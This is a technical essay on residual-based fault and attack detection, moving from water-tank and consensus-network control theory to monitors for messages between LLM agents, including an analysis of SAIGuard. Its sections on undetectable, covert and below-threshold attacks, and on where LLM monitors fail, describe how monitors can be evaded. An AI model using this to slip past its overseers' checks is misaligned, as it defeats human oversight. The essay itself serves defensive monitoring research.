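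Guo and colleagues give two ways for agent i to obtain agent j's prescribed velocity from messages. In Protocol I, j sends its position and the velocity command it has calculated. Agent i can then detect a broken motor, but not a wrong command, because j both reports the wrong command and follows it. In Protocol II, j sends its own position and those of all its neighbours, and i recalculates the command. Agent i can then detect both kinds of fault, provided all agents follow the same control rule.

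Protocol II protects less well against an attacker than against a fault, because j still supplies the data that i uses to check j. If j falsely reports that l is at 1, then i calculates j's command as (6 − 4) + (1 − 4) = −1. Agent j can then move in the wrong direction while the residual stays at zero. Agent i could detect this only if it had another source for l's position.

Guo and colleagues' third method replaces messages with sensors. If agents respond only to others within a distance r_c, a neighbour's neighbour is at most 2r_c away, so an agent that can sense everything within a slightly larger distance can measure all the positions it needs. A robot that responds to others within 5 metres would need a sensor range of just over 10 metres.

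Once the agents find a faulty neighbour, they need to coordinate its removal. When an agent stops responding to a neighbour, its own movement changes. Other agents may mistake this change for a fault and remove that agent too, which could start a chain reaction. Guo and colleagues therefore make all the agents remove faulty neighbours at the same scheduled moments and suspend their checks for the next step. In a simulation with eight agents, one stopped moving and another drifted away, but the rest still reached agreement. The paper reports no recall or false-alarm rates, so it gives little sense of how the method would perform with noisy sensors.

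### How many connections a network needs

A monitor that relies on messages needs enough routes for information to reach it without passing through compromised agents. In *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010) worked out how many routes are needed in linear consensus networks, where every node repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values until all the nodes agree. A single node that ignores its neighbours and keeps sending the same number eventually brings every other node to that number.

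The connectivity of a network is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would cut it into separate parts. A ring has a connectivity of 2, because removing one node leaves a connected chain, but removing two non-adjacent nodes splits it. Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish faulty nodes, which err independently, from malicious nodes, which know the whole network and may cooperate to avoid identification. Identifying k faulty nodes requires a connectivity of at least k + 1, while identifying k malicious nodes requires at least 2k + 1.

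| Connectivity | Misbehaving nodes every honest node can detect | Faulty nodes it can identify | Malicious nodes it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (a ring) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If k malicious nodes together separate an observer from part of the network, they can evade detection because everything the observer learns about that part passes through them. They can adjust their values to cancel that part's influence, so that the observer receives exactly what it would receive in some normal run. If the network has a connectivity of k + 1, at least one route avoids the malicious nodes.

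Identifying malicious nodes takes more routes because they can make honest nodes look malicious. Suppose 2k nodes separate the observer from the rest of the network, and half of them are malicious. The malicious half can choose values that fit two explanations equally well, one in which they sent false data and another in which the honest half did. The observer can detect the false data but can't tell which half sent it. In a ring, one malicious node can create this problem. A connectivity of 2k + 1 rules out the second explanation.

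Faulty nodes don't coordinate their errors in this way, and their errors would match a false explanation only by an unlikely coincidence. Identifying them still requires k + 1 routes, because if k nodes separate the observer from k faulty ones, the nodes in between could have caused the same errors.

These results hold for almost all choices of the averaging weights. If the chosen weights prevent identification in a sufficiently connected network, an arbitrarily small random change to them restores it with probability one. In practice, such a small change may not be enough, because weights very close to those that prevent identification may produce residuals too small to distinguish from noise.

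The method also requires each node to know every weight in the network and an upper limit, k, on the number of misbehaving nodes. Each node then builds residuals for every possible group of k + 1 other nodes. With k = 2, this means 1,140 groups in a network of 21 nodes and 161,700 in a network of 101. Pasqualetti and colleagues offer a less demanding method for networks made of weakly linked clusters, in which a node needs to know only its own cluster. The influence of the other clusters then acts as an unmodelled disturbance, so the node can identify only misbehaviour that exceeds a threshold.

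All of this assumes that each node, including a malicious one, sends the same value to all its neighbours. That is reasonable for a radio broadcast, but a software agent can easily send different values to different recipients. Classical results on agreement between computers cover this case, but they also require fewer than a third of the nodes to be malicious, however well connected the network is.

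The separation argument does not depend on averaging, so it also applies to the contract pipeline, where the checker alone separates the writer from the other components.

### Attacks that leave no residual

Even a well-connected system can't detect every false value. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define an attack as undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation. If y(x, a, k) is the reading at time k after the system starts in state x under attack a, the attack is undetectable when there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ such that

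```
y(x₁, a, k) = y(x₂, 0, k)   at every time k
```

If a monitor receives the same readings during an attack as in a normal run, it must give the same answer in both cases, whatever algorithm it uses. It will therefore either miss the attack or raise a false alarm in the normal run.

A node in a consensus network can carry out such an attack by lying about its starting value. Suppose 20 nodes are averaging their measurements, and one of them measures 20 but reports 30. If it then follows the rules, its messages are identical to those of an honest node that measured 30. The final average is too high by 0.5, and the other nodes can't detect the error unless they know that 30 is implausible.

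Undetectable attacks are easiest against a monitor that examines each moment's readings separately. Suppose

```
y = H x + v
```

where y lists the readings, x the unknown quantities and v the noise, and H is a matrix of known numbers that shows how each reading depends on x. The least-squares estimate and its residual are

```
x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ y
r  = y − H x̂
```

Now suppose an attacker chooses any vector c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

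```
x̂' = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ (y + Hc) = x̂ + c
```

and the new residual is

```
r' = (y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − H x̂ = r
```

The attack adds an error of c to the estimate but leaves the residual, including its noise, unchanged, so lowering the threshold doesn't help detect it.

For three estimators of the same quantity, H is a column of ones, so Hc adds the same amount to all three. If they report 99, 100 and 101, the combined estimate is 100 and the residuals are −1, 0 and 1. If an attacker adds 10 to each, the combined estimate becomes 110 and the residuals stay at −1, 0 and 1.

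To add Hc, the attacker has to control every reading for which Hc is not zero. Suppose two meters measure the flow in one pipe, two measure the flow in another, and a fifth measures the total. To falsify the first flow without leaving a residual, an attacker has to alter both meters on that pipe and the meter for the total. Changing the two flows by equal and opposite amounts leaves the total unchanged but requires altering the other four meters. Securing one meter on each of the two pipes prevents all attacks of this form, because any change to either flow would require altering a secured meter. With three estimators of one quantity, securing one of them is enough.

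False data is much harder to hide from a monitor that also uses the system's dynamics. Suppose three sensors measure the level in tank one, and an attacker adds 10 litres to all three readings. The readings still agree with each other, but an observer detects the jump because the pump has not added 10 litres. To leave no residual, the false addition must be present from the start and shrink by a tenth every minute, as real water would. In a stable system such as this tank, a perfectly hidden attack on the sensors alone therefore fades away.

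The same condition helps the attacker in an unstable system, where a deviation grows on its own. The attacker can start with an error far smaller than the noise and let it grow according to the system's own equations. An attacker who can change the system's inputs as well as its readings has more options. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo simulate two undetectable attacks, one that destabilises a power grid and one that steals water from a reservoir.

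### How much error can stay below the alarm

Most real monitors use thresholds, so an attacker can change the residual as long as it stays small enough to avoid an alarm. For a simple system, we can calculate how much damage this allows under the two alarm rules that Murguia and Ruths compare.

Take tank one with its observer gain of 0.4, and suppose that healthy noise gives the residual a standard deviation of 3. The attacker controls the level sensor and knows the observer's prediction, so they can set the residual to any value they like. A chi-squared test with α = 9 allows residuals of up to three standard deviations, or 9 litres. Apart from disturbances to the tank, the error in the estimate follows

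```
e(k+1) = 0.9 e(k) − 0.4 r(k)
```

If the attacker keeps r at 9, the error settles at −0.4 × 9 / 0.1 = −36. The observer then believes that the tank holds 36 litres more than it does, while the sensor reads 45 litres too high. More generally, in a system with a single state multiplied by A each step, where A is between 0 and 1, an attacker who causes no alarm can make the estimate wrong by at most

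```
L σ √α / (1 − A)
```

where L is the gain and σ is the residual's standard deviation. A controller that tries to keep the estimated level at 100 litres would leave the real level at 64.

The attacker has to build up to this gradually. A sudden error of 45 litres would produce a residual of 45 and an immediate alarm. If the sensor instead reads 9 litres too high at first, 12.6 a minute later and 15.8 a minute after that, each residual is 9. The observer moves its estimate towards each false reading, so the next error can be larger without increasing the residual.

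The CUSUM test, which adds up small residuals over time, limits the attacker more tightly. Its running total does not grow if z stays at or below the allowance b. With b = 1.5, the attacker can keep the residual at √1.5 standard deviations, or about 3.7 litres, indefinitely. This makes the estimate about 14.7 litres too high and the sensor reading about 18.4 litres too high, both well under half the errors possible under the chi-squared test. The attacker can exceed these values only until the total reaches the threshold.

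Monitors can also examine how residuals vary over time, since a healthy residual fluctuates and does not stay at a constant value such as 9. To pass this check, an attacker must imitate normal noise, which limits the lasting error they can introduce.

The formula also shows that residual tests offer little protection when A is close to 1, because the possible error grows without limit as A approaches 1. If tank one lost no water by itself, A would equal 1, and an attacker who kept the residual at 9 could add 3.6 litres to the error every minute for as long as the sensor's range allowed. The monitor would never raise an alarm, even with a correct model and a reasonable threshold.

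### When a neighbour's monitor exposes the attack

An attacker who controls both the pump and the level sensor of tank one can use a covert attack to do more damage without leaving a residual there. Suppose they reduce the pump's flow by 5 litres a minute, use a model of the tank to calculate how far the level has fallen, and add that amount to the sensor's reading. The level drops towards 50 litres while the sensor still reads 100, so the monitor at tank one receives exactly the readings it would receive without the attack.

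*Towards Distributed Accommodation of Covert Attacks in Interconnected Systems* (2020) describes such attacks as undetectable by design when the system is centralised. The two tanks show why dividing the monitoring between subsystems can help. The attacker has changed the level that tank one reports, but the flow into tank two still depends on tank one's real level. When the real level has fallen to 50 litres and the reported level is 100, 5 litres a minute flow into tank two, but the observer predicts 10. This is the same 50-litre error as in the first example, so the residual at tank two settles at −10.

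To hide this too, the attacker would need to control tank two's sensor and those of any further tanks the water reaches, until the effect became too small to notice. The neighbour's residual is therefore most useful when the physical link is strong and the neighbour's sensors are secure.

The neighbour may still be unable to locate the problem. The flow into tank two would also fall if the pipe between the tanks leaked, or if tank one's controller slowed the pump on purpose and an intruder altered the message on its way to hide the lower level. Tank one's monitor can't tell these cases apart, since it shows no fault in any of them. A flow sensor where the pipe leaves tank one could at least distinguish the leak from the other two, because it would still show the normal 10 litres a minute only if the pipe were leaking.

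Some researchers have moved from detecting attacks to keeping a system running during them. *Towards Distributed Accommodation of Covert Attacks in Interconnected Systems* extends a distributed detector by Barboni and colleagues with a step that compensates for the attacker's input, using a method engineers already apply to actuator faults. *Secure state and output estimation for accommodation of false data injection attacks* (Tabatabaei, Gallo and Al-Dabbagh, accepted in 2025) addresses the related problem of estimating a large system's true state despite false data.

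### Secret test signals

Unlike a covert attack, a replay attack doesn't require a good model of the system. The attacker records a sensor's readings during normal operation and later plays them back while interfering with the system. The recorded readings are genuine, so they follow the right dynamics and contain the right amount of noise. Gallo and colleagues show that a replay is likely to go undetected by an unknown-input observer if the attacker starts it when the current reading is close to the recorded one.

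The monitor can make old recordings recognisable by adding a small random signal to the system's input and keeping it secret. Suppose tank one's pump normally adds 10 litres a minute, and the controller now adds a random amount s(k) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 litres. The monitor knows s(k), so it can include it in the parity relation:

```
r(k) = y(k) − 0.9 y(k−1) − 10 − s(k−1)
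```

A genuine reading contains the response to the current signal, which cancels when the expected response is subtracted. A replayed reading contains the response to an old signal, so the residual includes that old response minus the current one. If the noise and the two responses are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3, replay raises the residual's variance from 9 to 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. The chance that the residual exceeds three of its original standard deviations in either direction rises from 0.27% to about 8%, so an alarm should come after about 12 readings on average.

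However, the pump now disturbs the tank even when there is no attack. The random signal alone makes the level vary with a standard deviation of about 6.9 litres. Halving the signal halves this variation but raises the average wait for an alarm to about 70 readings. An operator has to decide how much everyday performance to give up for faster detection.

A secret signal does not help against a covert attack. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo prove that in a linear system such a signal can't make an otherwise undetectable attack detectable, even if the attacker knows nothing about the signal. The covert attacker at tank one adds a correction to the sensor's readings instead of replacing them, so they still contain the tank's response to the secret signal.

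## What can serve as a residual when the messages are text?

In control engineering, a residual is the difference between a measured number, such as the water level in a tank, and the value an equation predicts for it. No equation predicts the sentence "The company must give ninety days' notice", and subtracting one sentence from another has no obvious meaning. A detector for text therefore needs substitutes for both the equation and the subtraction.

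| Part of the method | In the water tank | With text messages | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | The tank's equation | A model trained on clean messages, a second model that answers the same question, or a rule that answers should obey | A physical law that also holds in unfamiliar situations |
| Observed output | A level in litres | An embedding, an answer extracted from the message, or counts of what the agent did | Whatever the conversion leaves out |
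| Difference | Subtraction | Distance between embeddings, improbability, or a mismatch between answers | A unit, a sign and a fixed relation to harm |
| Noise | Random error of known spread | Rewording, reordering and other acceptable answers | A known distribution with an average of zero |
| Threshold | Calculated from the noise | Taken from the scores of clean messages | A link between the score and the size of the error |
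| Fault signature | Follows from the equations | Designed by checking each component against its own input, or learned by injecting faults | Certainty about which residuals stay at zero |

The biggest problem with text is that the size of a difference may not match the seriousness of the error. In the tank, the residual grows in proportion to the error. In a contract report, changing one word could put the company in breach, while a complete rewording may do no harm.

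Language models also have no known equation for the estimation error. Where engineers have such an equation, they can use it to prove how the residual behaves in a healthy system. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026), for example, shows that the residuals in a network of vehicles stay bounded when no sensor is faulty.

Fault signatures carry over better to text. Developers of the contract pipeline could check each component's output against only the input that component received. If the analyst misreads the contract and the writer repeats the mistake, the analyst's check should fail and the writer's should pass. But if the writer corrects the mistake, its output no longer matches its input, so both checks fail and the signature wrongly marks the writer as faulty.

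### Three conditions and three test messages

A useful residual has to rise more for harmful changes to a message than for harmless variation. The detector also must not compute its reference from the corrupted message. The observer in the tank partly failed this requirement because it adjusted to its faulty sensor. If the reference comes from redundant sources, those sources must not share errors.

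We can test these conditions on three reports from the contract pipeline. The first correctly states that a supplier needs 180 days' notice, because an old side letter replaces the standard clause. This report is unusual, but it should not raise an alarm. The second is fluent and typical but says "thirty days" where the contract requires ninety. The third counts the ninety days from the day the company sends its notice, as every model in the system does, but under the contract, they run from the end of the quarter.

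The table gives the likely result for each candidate. These results follow from how the residuals work and are not measurements.

| Candidate residual | Correct but unusual report | One wrong figure | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of an embedding | Probable false alarm | Probably missed | Missed |
| Improbability under a reference model | False alarm unless the model has the side letter | Detectable only if the model has the contract | Missed |
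| Disagreement between independent answers | No alarm if all sources have the side letter | Detected | Missed |
| Violation of a relation when the input changes | No alarm | Usually detected | Detected only if the relation involves the misread clause |
| Drift in telemetry | Possible false alarm | Missed unless the run was also unusual | Missed |

### Scoring the message itself

Let E(m) be the embedding of a message m, and let g be an autoencoder trained on the embeddings of clean messages. The reconstruction error is

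```
r(m) = ‖E(m) − g(E(m))‖²
```

The autoencoder has seen few messages like the report on the side letter, so it will probably reconstruct that report badly. It will probably do well on the report with the wrong figure, because the error hardly changes the embedding and many other contracts do require thirty days. The reference, g(E(m)), also comes from the message, so it contains no information about what this contract requires.

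A reference model can instead measure how improbable the message is. If the message consists of T tokens (words or parts of words), w₁ to w_T, and the reference model receives some context c, then

```
r(m) = −(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | c, w₁, …, w_{t−1})
```

where p is the probability that the reference model gives each token. If c includes the contract, the model should expect "ninety". Suppose it gives "ninety" a probability of 0.9 and "thirty" a probability of 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the right word adds 0.1 to the sum and the wrong word adds 4.6. But if the report has 200 tokens with an average score of 1, the wrong word raises that average only to about 1.02. A detector could use the highest score of any token instead of the average, but rare names would then cause alarms too.

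A detector that has only the message cannot tell whether "The notice period is thirty days" is correct, because the sentence is true of some contracts and false of others. A better model can't help, just as no algorithm can find an undetectable attack. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves a related result. Under its assumptions, a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications that would take too many resources to verify. The result does not apply to a checker with the resources to consult the contract.

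It also does not apply to a supervisor who receives extra data from the model that wrote the answer. Mason and Anand tested one such signal, the entropy of each token, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy would identify the wrong answer in a pair of one right and one wrong answer about 76% of the time. The models' stated confidence did worse than guessing, because it was highest for plausible fabrications. Entropy failed in the same way on citations, where it was lower for invented ones than for real ones.

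### Disagreement between independent answers

If n other models answer the same question from the same documents, the residual can be the share of them that disagree with the message:

```
r(m) = (number of answers that differ from the answer in m) / n
```

Using disagreement between models as a residual requires answers that a program can compare, such as a number of days. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which studies groups that include faulty or hostile agents, works with outputs such as numbers and binary labels. If five other models read a contract and all answer "ninety", a report of "thirty" gives a residual of 1. The models also need to answer without seeing each other's messages. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a single error can spread as agents reuse each other's text, until the group settles on a false consensus and there is no disagreement left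 to measure.

Keeping the models apart does not make their errors independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they offer only a few wrong answers. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a better checker may make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common with the model it checks.

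Choosing models from different companies may help, though the evidence is thin. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models and found that they shared some confident errors. One of these comparisons was based on only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

Developers can measure the problem for their own models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure for two models, based on repeated answers to the same questions:

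```
CWA = (cases where both give the same wrong answer)
      / (cases where at least one is wrong)
```

When at least one model is wrong, either both give the same wrong answer or their answers differ. CWA is therefore the share of these cases that comparing their answers misses. If CWA is 0.4, the comparison misses 40% of them, whatever threshold the developers choose.

### Changing the input

A detector can also test a component by changing its input in a way that should change its output predictably. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Suppose the detector adds 10 days to the notice period in the retrieved passages and runs the analyst again. The new answer should be 10 days longer, so if f(x) is the analyst's original answer and f(x′) is the new one, the residual is

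```
r = |f(x′) − f(x) − 10|
```

| Analyst's behaviour | Original answer | New answer | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Misreads the contract once | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Always answers "thirty" | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Always subtracts 60 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

The side letter causes no false alarm, because adding 10 days to its 180 should also make the answer 10 days longer. This method can also detect an error that all the models share. If the detector changes "from the end of the quarter" to "from the date of the notice", the last day of the contract should change. A model that ignores the clause gives the same date twice, so the test exposes the error without a second model that reads the clause correctly. However, someone has to think of testing that clause. The method also can't detect a forged contract, because the analyst's answers still change as they should when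 the detector edits the forged text.

Most messages do not have a relation this exact. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated approximate relations in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran the same task with and without an injected error and used another language model to score how much each agent's input and output had changed. The scores covered four kinds of error, including factual errors and hallucinations (confident statements without support). For each agent, they fitted a matrix that predicts the change in its output from the change in its input. Multiplying these matrices along the workflow predicts how strongly an error will affect the final answer. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of about 0.84.

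To locate a fault, Yu and colleagues take each agent's decline in performance, subtract the part explained by its upstream agents, and look for the largest remainder. When they disabled one agent as a test, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose performance had changed most. The remainder works much like a residual, but calculating it requires a reference run, and a working system usually has only the run that may be corrupted. Disabling an agent is also a much cruder fault than changing a number.

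### Drift in telemetry

Telemetry records what an agent did rather than what it wrote, such as how many steps it took and how many of its tool calls failed. If t is a list of these counts, and μ and Σ are their average and covariance in clean runs, the residual is

```
r = (t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ)
```

Engineers use this statistic in the chi-squared test, and it works on real numbers. If the system's own software records the counts, an agent can't falsify them by changing its message. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) applies a Kalman filter to each agent's health score, so the filter's residual can reveal gradual drift.

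Telemetry can show that an agent is stuck in a loop or that a tool has stopped working, but it is poor evidence about content. An agent takes no more steps to write "thirty" than to write "ninety". Finding the side letter may take several extra searches, so the correct report could be the one that causes an alarm.

### A threshold that needs no Gaussian noise

The scores of text messages rarely follow a known distribution, so developers can't calculate a threshold as they would for Gaussian noise. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) studies an approach that needs only clean examples. The developers score n clean messages that they did not use to train the detector, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the

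```
⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score
```

where α is the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 clean messages and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

This works because the score of a new clean message from the same kind of traffic is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when sorted with the other 999. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 1%. Ties can only reduce this probability, and the shape of the distribution makes no difference. With fewer than 99 clean messages, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so it can't provide a threshold for α = 0.01.

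The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of clean messages the developers might have collected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that one set may have unusually low scores by chance, which makes every later message look more suspicious. For 95% of sets of 999 independent messages, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

The bound holds only while clean traffic resembles the calibration data. If the company starts handling leases as well as supply contracts, clean reports about leases may score far above the old threshold. The same kind of change caused the false alarms on healthy city drives in the LiU-ICE competition. Even without such a change, messages from one request are related, so their scores may rise together. Developers can allow for this by calibrating on the highest score in each request, which limits the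 share of clean requests that cause any alarm.

The calculation doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't use any corrupted messages. A detector that gave every message a random score would still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but would catch only 1% of corrupted messages.

Corrupted messages in the calibration data usually reduce recall further. Suppose 20 of the 999 messages are corrupted and have the 20 highest scores. The 990th score then belongs to a corrupted message, so the detector would miss about half of similar future messages. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that this loss can be substantial. It also warns that if the corrupted messages score lower than clean ones, they can reduce the threshold and cause extra false alarms.

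### Bounding a language model's error

A limit on false alarms does not limit how wrong an undetected message can be. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, describe what such a limit would look like. In their formulation, the language model sets targets or other parameters every few seconds or minutes, while an ordinary controller does the fast work. If θ* is the ideal setting, the model returns

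```
θ = θ* + δ,   with   P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)
```

The error δ represents a hallucination, and β(ε) is an upper limit on the probability that the error is larger than ε.

Suppose a language model sets the pump rate for tank one, and the ideal rate is 10 litres a minute. The tank loses a tenth of its water each minute, so a constant error of 1 litre a minute eventually changes the level by 10 litres. If the model's errors never exceed 1 litre a minute and the tank starts at the ideal level, the level never differs from the ideal by more than 10 litres. This is an example of input-to-state stability, which means that a bounded disturbance has a bounded effect.

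A bound that holds only with high probability gives less protection. If β(1) = 0.01 and the errors are independent, there could be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 settings is wrong by more than 1 litre a minute. The formula also doesn't limit how large that error could be, unless β is known for larger values of ε.

Du and Chan call their stability result a "design template, not a theorem", because its assumption about errors would still have to be proved for each system. They consider finding a bound on these errors the most important open theoretical problem in the field. A model's output probabilities don't provide this bound, because models can be confident when wrong.

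The formulation also needs a measurable error, which is possible for a pump rate but not for a paragraph of advice with many acceptable versions. Developers can partly solve this problem by making agents send important facts in separate fields, such as the number of days and the start date. If the analyst then writes "thirty" instead of "ninety", the error in the number of days is −60, though any explanation around the fields remains unmeasured.

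### Observers for agents' messages

The nearest approach to observer-based fault isolation for language models seems to be the one that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapted from manufacturing. They divide an agent system's work into stages and describe it with the equations

```
x(k) = F x(k−1) + B u(k) + H z(k) + w(k)
y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)
```

Here k counts stages instead of minutes, u is the information a stage receives, y is what the monitor observes, and z is a disturbance that represents a fault. Zhang and colleagues estimate F and B from fault-free runs, where z is zero, and use the fitted model to calculate the residuals of a failed run. A fault at stage k should affect the residuals at that stage and later ones in a pattern that depends on F, H and C, so they look for the few disturbances that best explain all the residuals together.

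For an agent that calls tools, y consists of four telemetry measures, including the number of failed calls. For Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and write code, y is an embedding reduced to 16 numbers. The method identified the faulty step in 37.5% of the failed tool-calling runs and 39.3% of the failed Magentic-One runs. GPT-5.5, reading the whole record of each run, identified the faulty step in 16.5% and 31.5%, respectively.

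Modelling how errors spread helped more in some systems than in others. When Zhang and colleagues set F to zero, accuracy on the tool-calling runs fell by about 10 percentage points. On a third dataset, where the task was to name every faulty agent, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

The residuals in *AgentSoV* lack the guarantees that engineers would expect. The method assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, but Zhang and colleagues do not show that messages behave this way, and they report no false-alarm rate for clean runs. The inputs can also hide a fault. If the web-browsing agent returns a false claim and the orchestrator repeats it in the next instruction, the model treats that instruction as a legitimate input and predicts a response based on the claim, so the later residuals may be small.

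*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) uses a similar residual to detect when an agent's reasoning drifts. At each step, the method compares the text the agent retrieves with a prediction from the agent's internal state. It raises an alarm when the average squared difference over three steps exceeds the 95th percentile for normal runs. The paper notes that a stable system can still be wrong. The retrieved text also updates the agent's internal state, so repeated false evidence could gradually shift the predictions toward that evidence.

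No preprint available by early October 2026 appears to combine observer-based isolation of language-model messages with proven limits on false alarms or wrong attributions. Such work may exist under another name or outside the preprint literature. Du and Chan's survey, which does not claim to be exhaustive, also reports almost no formal stability analyses of systems with a language model in the loop, and lists no working examples of classical agreement methods extended to agents that exchange language.

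A more modest guarantee is possible without equations for the system's state. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) states rules that the agents should follow, called contracts, and uses records of the run to judge whether a violation is supported, ruled out or unknown. It proves that removing records can change a correct verdict of "supported" or "ruled out" to "unknown", but not to its opposite. This protects against overconfident diagnoses, provided that the remaining records are genuine.

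## How well do detectors trained on normal traffic find corrupted messages?

No one has yet proved a limit on how many corrupted messages a text residual will miss, so researchers have to measure this in experiments. Many train their detectors only on clean runs, which developers can collect before any attack happens. How well this works depends largely on what the detector compares each message with.

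### How SAIGuard scores a message

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines a message before its recipient acts on it. Suppose the retriever in the contract pipeline is about to send a passage to the analyst. SAIGuard first turns each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages into an embedding. It then attaches an embedding of the new passage to the analyst's embedding, and a row of zeros to every other agent's embedding.

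These numbers go into a graph neural network, which follows the channels between the agents. Each layer recalculates every agent's numbers from those of its neighbours. Shi and colleagues use two layers, so the passage can affect the checker's numbers in the first layer and the writer's in the second. Another network, the decoder, then tries to reconstruct the result:

```
x_i(0) = [h_i ; m_i]
x_i(l) = σ( combination of x_j(l−1) over the neighbours j of agent i )
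g      = pool(x_1, …, x_N)

x̂_i = D(x_i)        ĝ = pool(x̂_1, …, x̂_N)
e_i = ‖x̂_i − x_i‖²   e_g = ‖ĝ − g‖²
```

Here h_i describes agent i, m_i is the message embedding or zeros, σ is a simple nonlinear function and D is the decoder. x_i is the state of agent i after the last layer, and g combines these states into one for the whole system. The decoder has learned only from clean runs, so the reconstruction errors e_i and e_g serve as residuals.

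The network does not run the agents' language models, although Shi and colleagues call its calculations a simulation of the system. Its training also never compares the calculated states with what the agents do next. The network therefore shows which agents a message could reach, but nobody has tested whether it predicts how they would respond.

SAIGuard calculates the state x_i from the suspect message and the reconstruction x̂_i from x_i, so both sides of the comparison depend on that message, as with an ordinary autoencoder. Suppose a state consists of two numbers that are always equal in clean runs, and the decoder has learned to replace both with their average. If a corrupted message produces the state (3, 7), the decoder returns (5, 5) and the error is 8. If it produces (7, 7), the decoder returns (7, 7) and the error is zero, even if the correct state was (3, 3).

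SAIGuard has more context than an autoencoder that sees only the message, because it also uses the agents' descriptions. A passage about football should stand out when it reaches an analyst whose role and history concern contracts. But a message that wrongly says "thirty days" instead of "ninety days" fits that role just as well, so the descriptions probably won't help detect it.

Shi and colleagues justify the system-wide state with a pilot experiment on six agents. They attacked a tool that one agent used and compared the agents' states with those in a normal run. No agent's state changed by more than 3.00%, but the state of the whole system changed by 51.78%. They conclude that small local changes can build up into a large effect on the system.

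The pilot is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the system's state is the average of the agents' states, the two percentages can both be true only if the agents' states nearly cancel, leaving an average less than 6% as long as a typical agent's state. A small change is then a large percentage of that average. Shi and colleagues specify only that the order of the agents doesn't affect the combined state, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this effect.

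### Setting a threshold from the median

SAIGuard calculates its thresholds from the reconstruction errors of clean runs. If S is the set of these errors, then

```
MAD(S) = median of |s − median(S)|
τ(S)   = median(S) + k × 1.4826 × MAD(S)
```

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Shi and colleagues set k to 3 and calculate one threshold for agents and another for the system.

The median is useful because a few extreme errors barely affect it. Suppose nine supposedly clean runs give errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 9.0, but the last run contained an attack. The median is 1.4 and the MAD is 0.2, so the threshold is about 2.3. A threshold of the mean plus three standard deviations would be above 9, because the attack raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The detector would then miss the same attack if it happened again.

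If clean errors are Gaussian, the factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable with a standard deviation, and about 0.13% of the errors should exceed the threshold at k = 3. Squared errors often have a longer tail. If they followed an exponential distribution, for example, the same formula would flag 5.9% of them. SAIGuard also raises an alarm if any agent's error is too high, so false alarms become more likely as the number of agents grows. With eight agents and independent errors, at least one error would exceed the threshold in about 1% of clean checks in the Gaussian case and 38% in the exponential case.

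A conformal threshold would avoid this assumption, but it must be calibrated on clean messages that were not used in training. Shi and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on the training runs. The decoder has probably learned to reconstruct those runs better than new ones, so the thresholds may be too low for new traffic.

### What SAIGuard does after an alarm

SAIGuard can check several messages at once, one for each recipient. It raises an alarm if the system's error e_g or any agent's error e_i exceeds its threshold, and then flags the message to each agent whose own error is too high. If only e_g is too high, the published algorithm raises an alarm but flags no message, so it lets them all through.

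The remedy depends on where the flagged message came from. SAIGuard blocks malicious messages from outside the system. If an intruder has altered a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again. This keeps an honest sender in the conversation, but it only works if the sender's original message was correct, since an analyst that misread a contract may misread it again.

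### SAIGuard's results

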